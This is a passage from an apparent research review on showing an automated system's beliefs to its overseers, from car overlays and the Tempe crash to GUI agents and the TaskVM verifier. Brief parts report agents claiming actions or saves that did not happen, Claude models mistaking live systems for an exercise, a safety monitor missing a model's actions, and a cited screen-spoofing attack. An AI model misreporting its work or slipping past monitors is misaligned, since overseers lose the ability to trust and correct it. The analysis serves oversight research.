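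A person drove the car while the equipment recorded, and the researchers calculated the 2023 planning software's predictions and planned paths after the ride. The researchers also added the overlays to the other Ulm videos of real streets after filming. A viewer who noticed a mistake in an overlay would therefore have learned nothing about what the car on the screen was going to do. The studies show how people react to pictures of a car's supposed beliefs. An experiment with a working automated car would also have to check that the display matched the beliefs behind its steering, much as an experiment with the rota agent would.

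### Mistakes people noticed without being asked

In *Visualizing imperfect situation detection and prediction in automated vehicles*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2024) first repeated part of the 2022 study with 76 people, who watched the Ulm video with no layers and with all three. The layers again increased workload, and neither trust nor self-rated awareness changed significantly.

They then asked 22 people to film traffic that they thought an automated car would struggle with. Most filmed intersections or places with many pedestrians and cyclists, usually in daylight and good weather. Software added the class colours and a symbol for each pedestrian's intention, and the participants rated their own video with and without these overlays.

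Self-rated awareness rose from 16.4 to 20.3, and trust again stayed about the same (3.11 and 3.09). Ratings of how well the car recognised signposts fell from 5.1 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale, so people became more sceptical about one ability without trusting the car less overall. A study that measures only trust could miss this kind of change.

Participants reported many errors in their comments. The software mistook posts, pictures on the side of a bus and people behind a shop window for pedestrians in the street, and rubbish containers for cars. Participants also noticed that it missed cars directly ahead, large trucks, a trailer and several signs. One wrote that the software was slow to recognise a car coming from the right, and that there might have been a crash if that car hadn't stopped.

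So people can notice missing objects as well as wrong labels, at least when the display covers the scene itself. But the researchers didn't count the errors in each video, so we don't know what share the participants spotted. The conditions were also favourable, because the participants had filmed the scenes themselves, watched them at a desk and had nothing else to do.

However, one participant wrote that the display's flashing was distracting and made them notice some cars and pedestrians a little later. An overlay on the windscreen could therefore make it harder for overseers to watch the road themselves, which they need to do to check the overlay.

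People might get used to the flashing, or stop paying attention to it. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) had 50 people watch an eight-minute ride each morning and evening for three days. Every ride had an overlay from imperfect software. Average trust rose from 3.4 on the first day to 3.9 on the third, and people felt safer, but their self-rated awareness did not change.

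Jansen and colleagues attribute the rise in trust to repeated exposure to the car's uncertainty. But no group watched the rides without the overlay, so the rise might have come from watching six uneventful rides. Everyone also saw the videos in the same order, so the last rides may have been easier to watch.

The rise in trust looks a little like the start of complacency, because the car was still making mistakes. Half of the participants left comments, and 10 of those 25 complained of wrong or unreliable overlays, including people missed at a bus stop, a moped rider recognised very late, and a statue marked as a person. On the final evening, when average trust was close to its highest, one participant wrote that the car had missed "a large portion of lights, people, and bikes". The study can't show whether participants were becoming complacent, because it measured how they felt about the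 car and not how many of its mistakes they noticed each day.

### Spoken mistakes in a simulator

*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) went further by deliberately introducing errors. In a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset, 39 people each took three automated rides of about four to five minutes, in varying order. During each ride, a voice announced objects ahead and explained the car's actions.

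In one ride the voice was vague. It called every pedestrian a "road user", every car, motorbike or bicycle a "vehicle", and every traffic light a "traffic sign", without giving its colour. In the other two rides the voice was specific, so people could hear the car's mistakes. Omeiza and colleagues call these rides Specific (5) and Specific (50), after the percentage of perception errors. In Specific (5), one of the 22 statements was wrong, and in Specific (50), 12 of the 24 were wrong. A wrong statement might announce a van when the vehicle ahead was a car, or a cyclist when a pedestrian was crossing.

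The first three ratings in the table are averages on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants could also press a button whenever the car's driving or its explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Ride | Felt safety | Anxiety | Urge to take over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, errors hidden | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.3 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 statements wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.6 |
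| Specific, 12 of 24 statements wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.9 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious in the ride with 12 revealed errors than in either of the others. They also felt a stronger urge to take over in that ride than in the vague ride (p = .017), but the urge did not differ significantly between the two specific rides (p = .61). Passengers had no way to take over, so these results show only how much they wanted to.

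Felt safety was 4.89 in the ride with vague explanations and 4.93 in the ride with one error, a tiny and non-significant difference. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that vague explanations lowered feelings of safety. Hearing many errors instead of one did lower felt safety.

During the vague ride, the voice would have said "vehicle ahead" whether or not the automated vehicle had mistaken a car for a van, so the ride can represent both a car that hides one error and a car that hides 12. On this reading, revealing one error had no measurable effect on anxiety, while revealing 12 raised it by about 1.1 points. However, each kind of explanation was tested on a different route through the simulated town, and differences in traffic may account for part of the result.

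The button presses are the nearest thing in these studies to passengers reporting a car's mistakes. The ride with 12 errors had 11 more than the ride with one, and participants pressed the button about 3.3 more times. If every extra press was a reaction to an extra error, they flagged roughly

$$\frac{4.90 - 1.64}{12 - 1} \approx 30\%$$

of the errors. This is only a rough guess. The instructions asked people to report how they felt, so someone who noticed a harmless mistake and shrugged it off had no reason to press. After the ride, 25 of the 39 described the explanations as implausible in their comments, compared with three after the ride with one error. Most people evidently noticed that something was wrong, even if they didn't flag each case.

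Hearing errors may also have made people watch more closely. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but felt they had to keep checking that the car was making the right decisions. The eye-tracking data fit this comment, since people's gaze in the ride with 12 errors stayed closest on average to that of a researcher who deliberately watched the lane ahead and the objects the voice mentioned. But the paper's discussion describes the opposite pattern, and the rides took different routes, which could have affected where people looked.

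If the effect is real, some of the anxiety was useful, because a passenger who relaxes and looks at the buildings is more comfortable but unlikely to catch the vehicle's errors.

### Should a car reveal its harmless mistakes?

All the planted errors in the simulator were harmless because the car obeyed the traffic rules and avoided collisions whatever the voice said. Revealing them made people anxious about a car that was driving well, but hiding them can make people too confident in what the car perceives. The vague explanations were correct mainly because they gave so little detail. Yet after the ride that used them, one participant wrote that general words like "vehicle" made the car seem to understand its surroundings better, "because it gives a correct explanation".

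*Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles* (Kaufman, Kirsh and Weibel, 2024) gives a fictional example of how a display might reassure a passenger. A mother and her teenage son are riding in an automated taxi through heavy rain. The car tells the mother not to worry because it has never crashed, but this doesn't reassure her. It then shows her all the vehicles it has detected and where it predicts they will go, and she decides that she can rely on it. Her son, who is learning to drive, wants to know why the car is changing lanes, so the car explains the reason to him.

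The example assumes that the car can handle the conditions. A less capable car could show the mother an equally neat picture, and in heavy rain she might not see enough of the road to notice what the picture left out. Kaufman and colleagues do say that passengers need to know when not to trust a car, but passengers can't learn this from a display that shows the same confidence in all conditions.

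Jansen and colleagues cite an experiment by Woide and colleagues, which suggested that showing a car's detections helps to build trust only if passengers can check them against the real world. On an empty road, for instance, passengers have nothing to check. This is encouraging because it suggests that people don't simply believe whatever the screen shows.

The best argument for hiding harmless mistakes is that passengers who can't intervene gain nothing from seeing them. Learning that the car has confused a van with a bus only spoils their journey, and it might put them off a car that drives more safely than they do. The information could go instead to the developers, or to remote staff who can act on it. Colley and colleagues doubted that manufacturers would show customers their cars' failings, and suggested putting such overlays online to teach the public what the technology can and can't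 do.

On the other hand, harmless mistakes can be evidence about how good a car is. Suppose a passenger thinks it equally likely that their car mislabels 5% of objects or 50% of them, and then hears ten specific descriptions, three of which are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that they are in the worse car is now

$$\frac{0.5^{10}}{0.5^{10} + 0.05^{3} \times 0.95^{7}} \approx 92\%.$$

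If only one description had been wrong, the chance would have been about 3%. With vague descriptions, it would have stayed at 50% however many objects the car had mislabelled. So it is sensible for a passenger to become nervous after three errors in ten, provided that cars that mislabel vans are also more likely to make dangerous mistakes.

The disagreement depends on that condition, and none of these studies tests it. A car can label something wrongly and still brake correctly for it, as the simulated car always did. Some participants praised the car for reacting to obstacles even when it named them incorrectly. But a car that often mistakes pedestrians for cyclists will also tend to predict their speed wrongly, which matters a great deal at a crossing.

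The studies also don't show how much trust would have been appropriate. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that finding out would require measuring the car's ability and comparing cars of different ability. The simulator experiment did vary the number of errors, and participants felt less safe as errors increased, which is at least the right direction. But the driving was equally safe each time, so arguably their sense of safety shouldn't have changed at all.

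A possible compromise is to apply the rule for choosing beliefs to their wording too, and describe each belief only as specifically as the car's next decision requires. If the car would stop for anyone on the crossing, "someone is crossing" is true and easy to check, and it doesn't alarm a passenger over whether that person is on a bicycle. The vague voice in the simulator sometimes did this, as when it said "road user". But it also said "traffic sign" for a red light, which left out the colour that the car's decision depended on. One participant said they would be more comfortable if the car told them whether the light was red or green.

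## Leaving drivers and remote staff time to step in

Unlike the passengers in those experiments, some people have the job of intervening. Test drivers sit at the wheel of experimental cars, ordinary drivers take over when partly automated cars reach their limits, and remote staff help driverless cars that get stuck. A belief display can help them only if it reveals a mistake early enough for the person to react and the car to stop, which can take about three seconds on a city road.

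### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software classified the woman as the car approached.

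| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (an unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
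| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that each time the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. So although it tracked her for more than five seconds, it did not recognise that she was walking towards the car's lane.

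The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking by one second in such cases, because a false alarm might otherwise cause a violent manoeuvre. It did not alert the operator during that second. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software still couldn't prevent the crash within its braking limits, so it planned a gentle slowdown and sounded an alarm.

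The operator had a tablet that showed the route and the car's movement, but not what the software had detected. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it from about six seconds before the impact until about one second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's failure to deal with complacency as one of the contributing factors. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber rarely reviewed videos of its operators, and about five months before the crash it had cut each car's crew from two people to one.

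### How much time there was

At 43 mph, or 19.2 metres per second, the car would cover about 108 metres in 5.6 seconds and 23 metres in 1.2 seconds. Suppose that an operator takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², which was the software's own limit. The distance needed to stop is

$$19.2 \times 1.5 + \frac{19.2^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 29 + 26 = 55 \text{ metres}.$$

The car would cover 55 metres in about 2.9 seconds, so the operator had to begin reacting at least that long before impact. Police tests suggested that the car could brake harder than assumed in this calculation, at about 9 m/s², which moves the deadline to about 2.6 seconds before impact.

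An attentive operator might not have seen the woman as soon as the software did. The car was coming out of a curve until 3.9 seconds before impact, and drivers in a curve don't usually look beyond their own lane. That leaves about a second to notice her and 1.5 seconds to react, which fits the NTSB's estimate that an attentive operator had two to four seconds to do both. The NTSB concluded that such an operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

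When the software recognised the emergency, it was too late for a person to step in, but hard braking might still have stopped the car in time. Stopping from 19.2 m/s at 9 m/s² takes about 20 metres, and the car had 23. However, the software limited braking to 7 m/s², which was too weak to stop the car in that distance, and also limited how quickly braking could build up. Under both limits, braking at once would still have left an impact speed of about 34 mph, compared with the actual 39.

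Volvo, which made the car, had fitted it with a collision warning and automatic brakes, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of how she walked. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. An operator who reacted in 1.5 seconds and then braked as hard as possible would have hit her at roughly 11 mph.

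### What a display of the changing label could have done

Suppose the tablet had shown a box around the woman, with its label and predicted path. At the 2.9-second deadline, the label was switching between "vehicle" and "other". An operator looking at a phone would have missed this. The streetlights lit the woman's path well enough that an operator watching the road would have seen her crossing and recognised the danger without a label.

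The display would have been most useful to an operator who had seen the woman but assumed that the car had detected her too and was about to brake. A predicted path along the next lane would have shown that the software hadn't predicted that she would cross. The label would have helped less, because "bicycle" is nearly right for a woman pushing a bicycle, and "vehicle" might have looked like a harmless mistake. Uber also expected its operators to take over only when a collision was imminent, not because the software had misclassified something, so an operator who noticed the wrong label would have had a reason to wait.

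Checking a tablet also takes time. The vehicle would have travelled 19 metres during a one-second glance, and an attentive operator had only about a second to spare. Marks on the windscreen would avoid some of this delay, although they can be distracting too.

A sound could have reached an operator who was looking elsewhere. If the car had chimed whenever an object's label changed twice within two seconds, it would have chimed 4.2 seconds before impact, 1.3 seconds before the deadline. Whether such a chime is a good idea depends on how often the labels of harmless objects change that quickly. Uber was already delaying emergency braking because it worried about false alarms, so the chime might have sounded often enough for operators to ignore it.

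Correcting the software was a better solution. Uber later changed it to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. It then ran the revised version on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have begun braking more than four seconds before it.

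The record of labels could also have been useful before the crash. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Earlier recordings probably contained the same flickering labels and lost histories. A developer reviewing them at a desk would have had hours rather than one second to notice the problem.

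### Drivers who wait to be told

The car gave the operator in Tempe almost no warning. Earlier or fuller information might help drivers step in, but it can also encourage them to wait.

*Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019) tested 30 drivers in a simulator of a partly automated car travelling at 70 mph. The car could keep its lane and speed but couldn't steer around stopped vehicles, so the drivers had to take over when one blocked their lane. During the drive, they also searched for the letter Q among Os on a touchscreen. They earned a point for each completed search and lost 15 if they came within 76 metres of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes.

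Each driver took three rides, with different spoken messages. The times in the table run from the moment when the stopped vehicle appeared.

| Message | Time before taking control | Distance left when changing lanes | Share of time looking at the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 s | 97 m | 18% |
| "Stopped vehicle ahead" | 8.0 s | 130 m | 12% |
| "Stopped vehicle ahead", then "Take control now" | 9.9 s | 85 m | 12.5% |

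Drivers waited significantly longer with the fullest message than with the plain one, though not significantly longer than with no message. At 70 mph, the difference between 130 and 85 metres is about a second and a half of safety margin. Petersen and colleagues treat the longer wait as a sign of trust, and it did give drivers more time for the touchscreen. But it is a disadvantage for an overseer whose job is to catch errors, because it leaves less time to step in.

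The plain message reports a belief about the road, and the fuller one adds advice. The timing suggests that the advice caused the difference. The advice, "Take control now", came about nine seconds after the stopped vehicle appeared, and drivers took control about a second later on average. The plain message came at about the same point, but the average driver took control a second before it came. Drivers who knew that an instruction was coming may have waited for it.

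All the messages in this experiment were correct. A car that failed to detect a stopped vehicle would not give the "Take control now" message, and a driver who had learned to wait for it would be worse off than one who had never heard it. Drivers could notice a missing warning only by looking at the road, and both kinds of message reduced the time they spent doing so.

Displays of uncertainty have had better results. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues had 34 people ride for 20 minutes in a simulated automated car while doing a visual search task on a tablet. Fog came and went, and for one group a stylised heartbeat on the instrument panel sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as visibility fell. The panel flashed red for half a second whenever the rate rose. The automation failed once, and the car then gave everyone seven seconds' warning to take over.

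Drivers who had the heartbeat display adjusted where they looked according to the level of uncertainty, knew more about the situation before the failure and took over more safely. They also reported a higher workload and did worse on the search task. Drivers without the display could have learned about the fog by looking up, so it probably helped mainly by signalling when to look. This kind of display suits overseers who have a good view of the road but aren't using it.

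Kunze and colleagues also describe two experiments from 2013. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed drivers an uncertain-looking face in unclear situations, which increased the time remaining before a collision. Helldin and colleagues used seven bars to show how well the car could cope. Drivers who saw the bars spent longer looking away from the road but still took over faster than those who didn't.

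Kunze (2019) points out in *Enhancing user experience and safety in the context of automated driving* that a driver who is busy with something else may not notice such a display changing. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018) therefore looked at conveying uncertainty by touch, through the driver's seat, in *Preliminary evaluation of variables for communicating uncertainties using a Haptic seat*. But even a display that drivers always notice won't warn them of an error if the car's uncertainty is low, and a car can be confidently wrong. Uncertainty rose when visibility fell in the fog experiment, but a display driven by visibility would have shown nothing unusual in Tempe, where the road was dry and lit.

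### In-car agents that are often wrong

Two experiments at Virginia Tech are more relevant to misperception, because the car's information was sometimes false. In *The Effects of Transparency and Reliability of In-Vehicle Intelligent Agents* (2022), a small humanoid robot beside the driver described events and asked the driver to take over when necessary. Everything it said was accurate for 13 drivers, but only 60% was accurate for the other 12.

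The researchers paused the simulation without warning and tested what the drivers had noticed around them. Drivers with the unreliable robot scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.81 for the others, and reported putting in more effort. They may have used up attention trying to reconcile the robot's statements with the road, as the researchers suggest, or accepted some of the false statements. Either way, a display of wrong beliefs may also make the overseer's own understanding of the surroundings less accurate.

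The false information did not measurably reduce trust, and drivers followed requests to take over about as often whether the robot was reliable or not. That rate was highest, at 100%, when the unreliable robot gave its reasons without being asked. The experiment had so few drivers that it could have missed a moderate effect. It also didn't record whether drivers recognised individual statements as false, so it can't show how many errors they caught.

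When the robot gave reasons only on request, drivers asked for them less than 20% of the time. One driver who preferred to hear the reasons automatically wanted to confirm that the system had detected the situation correctly, which is the purpose of a belief display. Another pointed out that asking takes time. So if an overseer may have to act within seconds, the display should probably show the important belief automatically.

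*The Effects of System Transparency and Reliability on Drivers' Perception and Performance* (2023) reports the second experiment, with 53 people. Drivers took longer to take over with the reliable agent than with the unreliable one. A middle level of information gave drivers better situation awareness and a lower workload, but only when the agent was reliable. Drivers may have taken over more slowly because they relaxed when the agent was usually right. But at least one other experiment with such agents has found faster takeovers with a reliable agent, so this result is tentative.

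### Remote assistants and flawless detections

A remote assistant works in a control room and helps an automated car out of situations it can't handle. The car first comes to a safe stop, which removes most of the time pressure. The assistant then has to work out why the car stopped and what it should do next, using only camera images and data from the car.

Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested whether marking the car's detections in the video would help. They divided 114 people, recruited online, into four groups. One group saw plain video from the front camera, and the other three saw video with vehicles and pedestrians marked by boxes, by colouring, or by both. Everyone watched seven simulated scenes in which the car stopped, for example at a construction site or behind an accident.

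The displays made no significant difference to how well people felt they understood the car and could predict it. The averages on a five-point scale were 3.13 with plain video, 3.18 with boxes, 3.17 with colours and 3.08 with both. Self-rated situation awareness didn't differ significantly in any of the seven scenes, and neither did trust. Given the group sizes and the spread of scores, boxes are unlikely to have raised the understanding score by more than about a third of a point, although a smaller benefit is possible.

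There was a weak overall effect on complacency, but no two groups differed significantly. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. The text reports the lowest complacency for colouring, but the table gives colouring the highest score, 3.14, and puts a box around the lowest, 2.75. It is safest to draw no conclusion from this result.

We can learn little from these results about catching misperceptions, because the displayed detections were always correct. The participants also had no decision to make. They watched the car stop and then filled in questionnaires about familiar, undramatic, clearly visible scenes. Brandt and colleagues suggest giving people a real task, such as confirming that the car can continue, and testing the displays in harder conditions. They cite another experiment in which visual aids did improve situation awareness in fog or rain.

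Brandt and colleagues point out that if a single box surrounds several pedestrians, the assistant can't tell whether the car has detected all of them or only one. Colouring each person separately avoids this. They also argue that colouring shows why the software recognised an object. This seems to claim too much, because coloured pixels show which part of the image the software assigned to the object, not which features led it to choose "pedestrian".

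### Correcting the car's picture

A remote assistant who finds a mistake could steer the car past the problem, but that requires a fast, reliable connection and a good sense of the car's surroundings. The assistant could instead correct the mistake and let the car drive itself. Johannes Feiler and Frank Diermeyer of the Technical University of Munich proposed this in 2021 and called it "perception modification".

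Suppose a branch hangs over the road and the car mistakes it for a solid obstacle. The car stops and sends its camera images and its map of nearby obstacles to the control room. The remote assistant compares the two, sees that the car could pass safely under the branch, and marks that area as free. The car's planning software then works out a new path from the corrected map, and the car drives on, still checking for other obstacles.

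This lets the overseer edit the belief display as well as read it. It can also expose a display that has nothing to do with the agent's behaviour. If the remote assistant marks the branch as harmless and the planned path doesn't change, either something else made the car stop or the car isn't using the displayed map to plan.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, said in 2024 that its cars can send questions about a confusing scene to staff called fleet response agents. The agents can tell the car that a lane is closed, for instance, or propose a path. The car considers the answer along with its other information and stays in control of the driving. Waymo's description of its own service does not measure how often staff spot mistakes or introduce new ones.

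If an assistant adds an obstacle that isn't there, the car will probably wait or take a detour, but if the assistant removes a real one, the car may hit it. A cautious system could accept additions immediately but limit removals to a small area and a short time, and make the car drive through that area slowly. The assistant would also need a fresh image before removing anything, because a pedestrian may have walked into the area since the last one was taken.

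Remote correction works best when the car detects a problem. If it mistakes a branch for a wall, it stops, and remote staff have time to look. But nothing prompts it to stop or request help when it mistakes a person crossing the road for a vehicle in the next lane. In the Tempe crash, the software had a planned path until 1.2 seconds before impact, which would have been far too late to call a control room. As with the failed backup, catching such an error takes a separate source of information, which would have to slow the car before anyone had worked out what was wrong.

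## Showing the state a software or web agent is working on

A software agent can usually wait for approval, so its overseer has more time than a test driver. But the overseer can't see the agent's environment directly, as a driver can see the road. For instance, the open pages may not show whether a server accepted a change, and people often find out only from the agent's report.

### How software agents misperceive

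Many agents operate ordinary programs by taking a screenshot, deciding what to do, clicking or typing, and taking another screenshot. The screen can change while the agent is deciding. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) calls an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but no longer is when the agent acts. For example, someone else may take the last free meeting room while the agent is working out how to book it. According to *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), most of these agents don't update an unfinished decision when the screen changes. An agent can also look too soon after acting and mistake a half-loaded page for the result.

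Agents can also misread a screen that hasn't changed, partly because a screenshot leaves out so much. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) points out that screenshots don't show hidden state such as the clipboard's contents, and that a saved file and an unsaved one may differ on screen by only one character in the title bar. According to *Tactile* (2026), agents working from screenshots usually can't tell whether a button is enabled or which text box will receive their typing.

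Agents may also assume that a change went through, as the backup and rota agents did. The software around a model sometimes encourages this. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the tools that connect language models to the screens of other programs. In a web agent called Skyvern, one function carried out an action and reported it as completed without looking at the page again. Another web agent reported that it had saved a file when it had not written the file.

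An agent can also mistake a live system for a test one, as the Claude models did when they took real organisations' systems for part of an exercise. An agent making this mistake at a company might delete real customer records. If its display read "Connected to: test database", an overseer who knew the database was live would at least have a chance to step in.

Shao and colleagues describe an incident in which a user asked UI-TARS-desktop, an agent that operates desktop programs, to send a greeting on WhatsApp. The agent minimised its main window and kept a small, transparent status window on top of the desktop. It typed the message, then clicked where it saw the Send button. But the status window was covering that spot and received the click, so the greeting was never sent.

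The agent had aimed at the right place on the screenshot, but its click tool hadn't checked which window would receive the click. If the agent then assumed the message had been sent, a status line reading "Greeting sent" would have let the user check that belief against the chat. Designers also need to keep such a line from blocking clicks, because the window that got in the way was itself a status display.

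Shao and colleagues confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source agents. Some were crashes or endless loops, but 119 led to wrong behaviour without any signal that would have stopped the agent. These numbers don't measure how often agents go wrong in use. The researchers confirmed 99 faults from users' and developers' reports, then searched the other programs for the same faults and counted each one they could reproduce.

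These failures were all accidents, but an attacker can also make an agent misperceive its screen, as Liu, He and colleagues demonstrated in *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026).

### Perception, grounding and reasoning errors

A belief display can help with only some of an agent's mistakes, so it helps to know how common each kind is. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' failures in a purpose-built word processor into three kinds. An agent that has to save a document makes a perception error if it misreads "Not saved" as "Saved", a grounding error if it means to click Save but clicks Print, and a reasoning error if it decides to close the document before saving it.

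A language model labelled the failed runs by cause, and four volunteers with computer science backgrounds also judged the causes. The table gives their results for one agent, Agent-S3, across four comparisons. It covers only the standard interfaces, where the agent completed 18–26% of its runs.

| Cause of failure | Share of all runs, labelled by a model | Share of all runs, labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
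| Perception | 7–8% | 12–15% |
| Grounding | 42–47% | 33–38% |
| Reasoning | 25–30% | 26–33% |

Belief displays could still help even though perception errors were the least common, because a grounding error can easily lead to a false belief one step later. An agent that clicked Print by mistake may then believe that it has saved the document, and a display could reveal that belief. To catch the wrong click itself, an overseer would need a mark on the screenshot showing where the agent is about to click.

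People attributed errors to perception nearly twice as often as the labelling model did. The model may have missed some of the same on-screen details as the agent. If so, any safeguard in which one model checks another's reading of a screen could miss these errors too.

The experiment also suggests that changing the program's own interface can reduce errors without a separate display for the overseer. Agents see a program as a series of separate screenshots, so they can miss a message that fades after a second or a label that appears only when the pointer is over a button. With larger buttons and permanently visible labels, Agent-S3's success rate rose from 26% to 49%, and grounding failures fell from 42% to 12% of runs. Reasoning failures rose from 25% to 37%, possibly because more runs got far enough to fail at planning. A permanent "Not saved" message would help the rota agent in the same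 way, and would also help its overseer.

### Desired, preserved and observed values

The most fully developed display of this kind is TaskVM, which Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Task-State Governance*. In their example, an agent must move a briefing to the following day, update the calendar and tell the team, without changing an existing flight booking. A list of the agent's planned steps wouldn't show the user which changes have taken effect or whether the booking is unchanged.

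TaskVM shows up to three values for each item, next to the live application. The desired value is what the user wants, such as "Wednesday" for the briefing. The preserved value is something the agent must leave alone, such as the flight's date. The observed value is what the application currently displays. Changing the desired value doesn't change the observed one, so the two differ until a new look at the screen shows that the agent has made the change. A task counts as complete only if

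$$(S_{\text{observed}} \models S_{\text{desired}}) \land (S_{\text{observed}} \models S_{\text{preserve}}),$$

which means that the observed state satisfies both the user's wishes and the user's restrictions.

In TaskVM, a separate verifier decides whether the agent has finished the task. It takes fresh screenshots and compares them with the desired and preserved values. It also looks for evidence that the agent actually made the change, so that a date that was already right doesn't count as the agent's work. If a colleague edits the same entry in the meantime, TaskVM marks a conflict and asks the user to resolve it. If the user pauses the task and revises the goal, TaskVM discards any action the agent was still working out from the old goal.

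The interface also separates actions by whether the agent can undo them. The agent can reverse some, such as ticking a box, and can only make up for others, for example by sending a correction after a wrong announcement. Others, such as a completed payment, are final.

TaskVM takes its observed values from a separate reading of the screen, not from the agent's beliefs, so they can be right when the agent is wrong. This avoids the problem of an agent that states one belief and acts on another. For a user who only wants to know whether the briefing has moved, these values are probably more useful than the agent's beliefs.

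But an overseer can't tell from an observed value what the agent will do next. The rota agent's screen would show "Observed: not saved" whether the agent was about to save again or close the tab, and only the agent's belief would show which. TaskVM therefore supplies the observed values an overseer needs to check a belief display, but it doesn't replace the display.

### How independent is the verifier?

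The verifier and the agent have separate prompts and don't share their reasoning, so the agent's reasoning can't persuade the verifier of something false. This matters because Anthropic's monitor missed almost all of Mythos 5's actions when it was shown the model's reasoning. However, Yang and colleagues used the same model, GPT-5.6-sol, for both, and acknowledge that the agent and verifier may make the same mistakes.

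As a rough example, suppose that in 10 of 100 tasks an agent wrongly believes it has saved its work, and that a verifier misses 10% of such errors. If the verifier's mistakes are independent of the agent's, it will miss about one of the ten errors. If whatever misled the agent also misleads the verifier half the time, it will miss about five. Using a different model as the verifier would probably help, though less than giving it a different source of information.

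TaskVM deliberately uses only information that a person could see on the screen. Users can therefore check every value themselves, but the verifier can't query the calendar's server for the date it has stored. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a booking page shows a new date, but this doesn't prove that the airline has processed a refund. The verifier can also miss a notification that appears for less than a second, or a value hidden behind another window.

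Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with two ordinary agents built on the same model, one that acted directly on screenshots and one that planned first. The 36 tasks took place in simulated office, social and content applications. Many tasks included a complication, such as a change of goal or a request to undo something. A grading program with access to the applications' true state checked the results.

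| System | Tasks that passed every check | Average share of checks passed | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskVM | 21 of 36 | 87% | 19,960 s |
| Direct agent | 18 of 36 | 76% | 9,010 s |
| Planning agent | 17 of 36 | 74% | 6,695 s |

The direct agent often stopped before a web page had finished saving, and the planning agent sometimes altered neighbouring fields in a form. Checking the screen again should catch both mistakes. But TaskVM's lead of three tasks in 36 could easily be due to chance, and the researchers derived the tasks from TaskVM's design, which probably favoured it. Some checks also required the system to undo earlier work, and the other two agents had no function for doing so.

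TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent (roughly nine minutes per task, up from four) and still failed to reach the required final state in 14 of the 36 tasks. The headline scores don't separate results the verifier wrongly approved from those it correctly did not approve, which is what an overseer would most want to know.

### More trust, but not clearly better answers

In the user study, 37 people supervised an agent under two conditions, one with TaskVM and the other with a chat window beside a video of the agent's screen. The researchers replayed recorded runs so that the agent made the same mistakes at the same times in both conditions. Partway through each task, something unexpected happened, such as a simulated colleague changing a record, and the participant had to step in. After some of these surprises, participants rated their confidence and then answered three questions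 about what the agent had changed, what its current goal was, and what it had to leave alone.

| Measure | TaskVM | Chat window |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent (1–7) | 5.54 | 4.36 |
| Questions answered correctly | 84.8% (56 of 66) | 73.3% (44 of 60) |
| Average confidence | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| Sets of three questions answered entirely correctly | 57.1% | 45.0% |
| Overconfidence (confidence minus the row above, before rounding) | 13.2 points | 25.8 points |

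The difference in trust is statistically significant (p = .003). The difference in correct answers looks promising, but only eight people answered questions in both conditions, and the paired difference was not significant. Three did better with TaskVM, two with the chat window, and three did equally well with both. The overconfidence figures are based on about 20 sets of answers per condition, and Yang and colleagues report them only descriptively.

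Trust therefore rose by more than a point although the agent was equally reliable in both conditions. The study doesn't establish that TaskVM helped people catch the agent's mistakes, since 18 interventions had succeeded with each interface by the end of the task. If it did help, the higher trust would be appropriate, because an agent is safer to rely on when someone can correct it.

Even this tie is hard to interpret. If each person's two results were independent, about nine people should have succeeded with both interfaces:

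$$\frac{18}{37} \times \frac{18}{37} \times 37 \approx 9.$$

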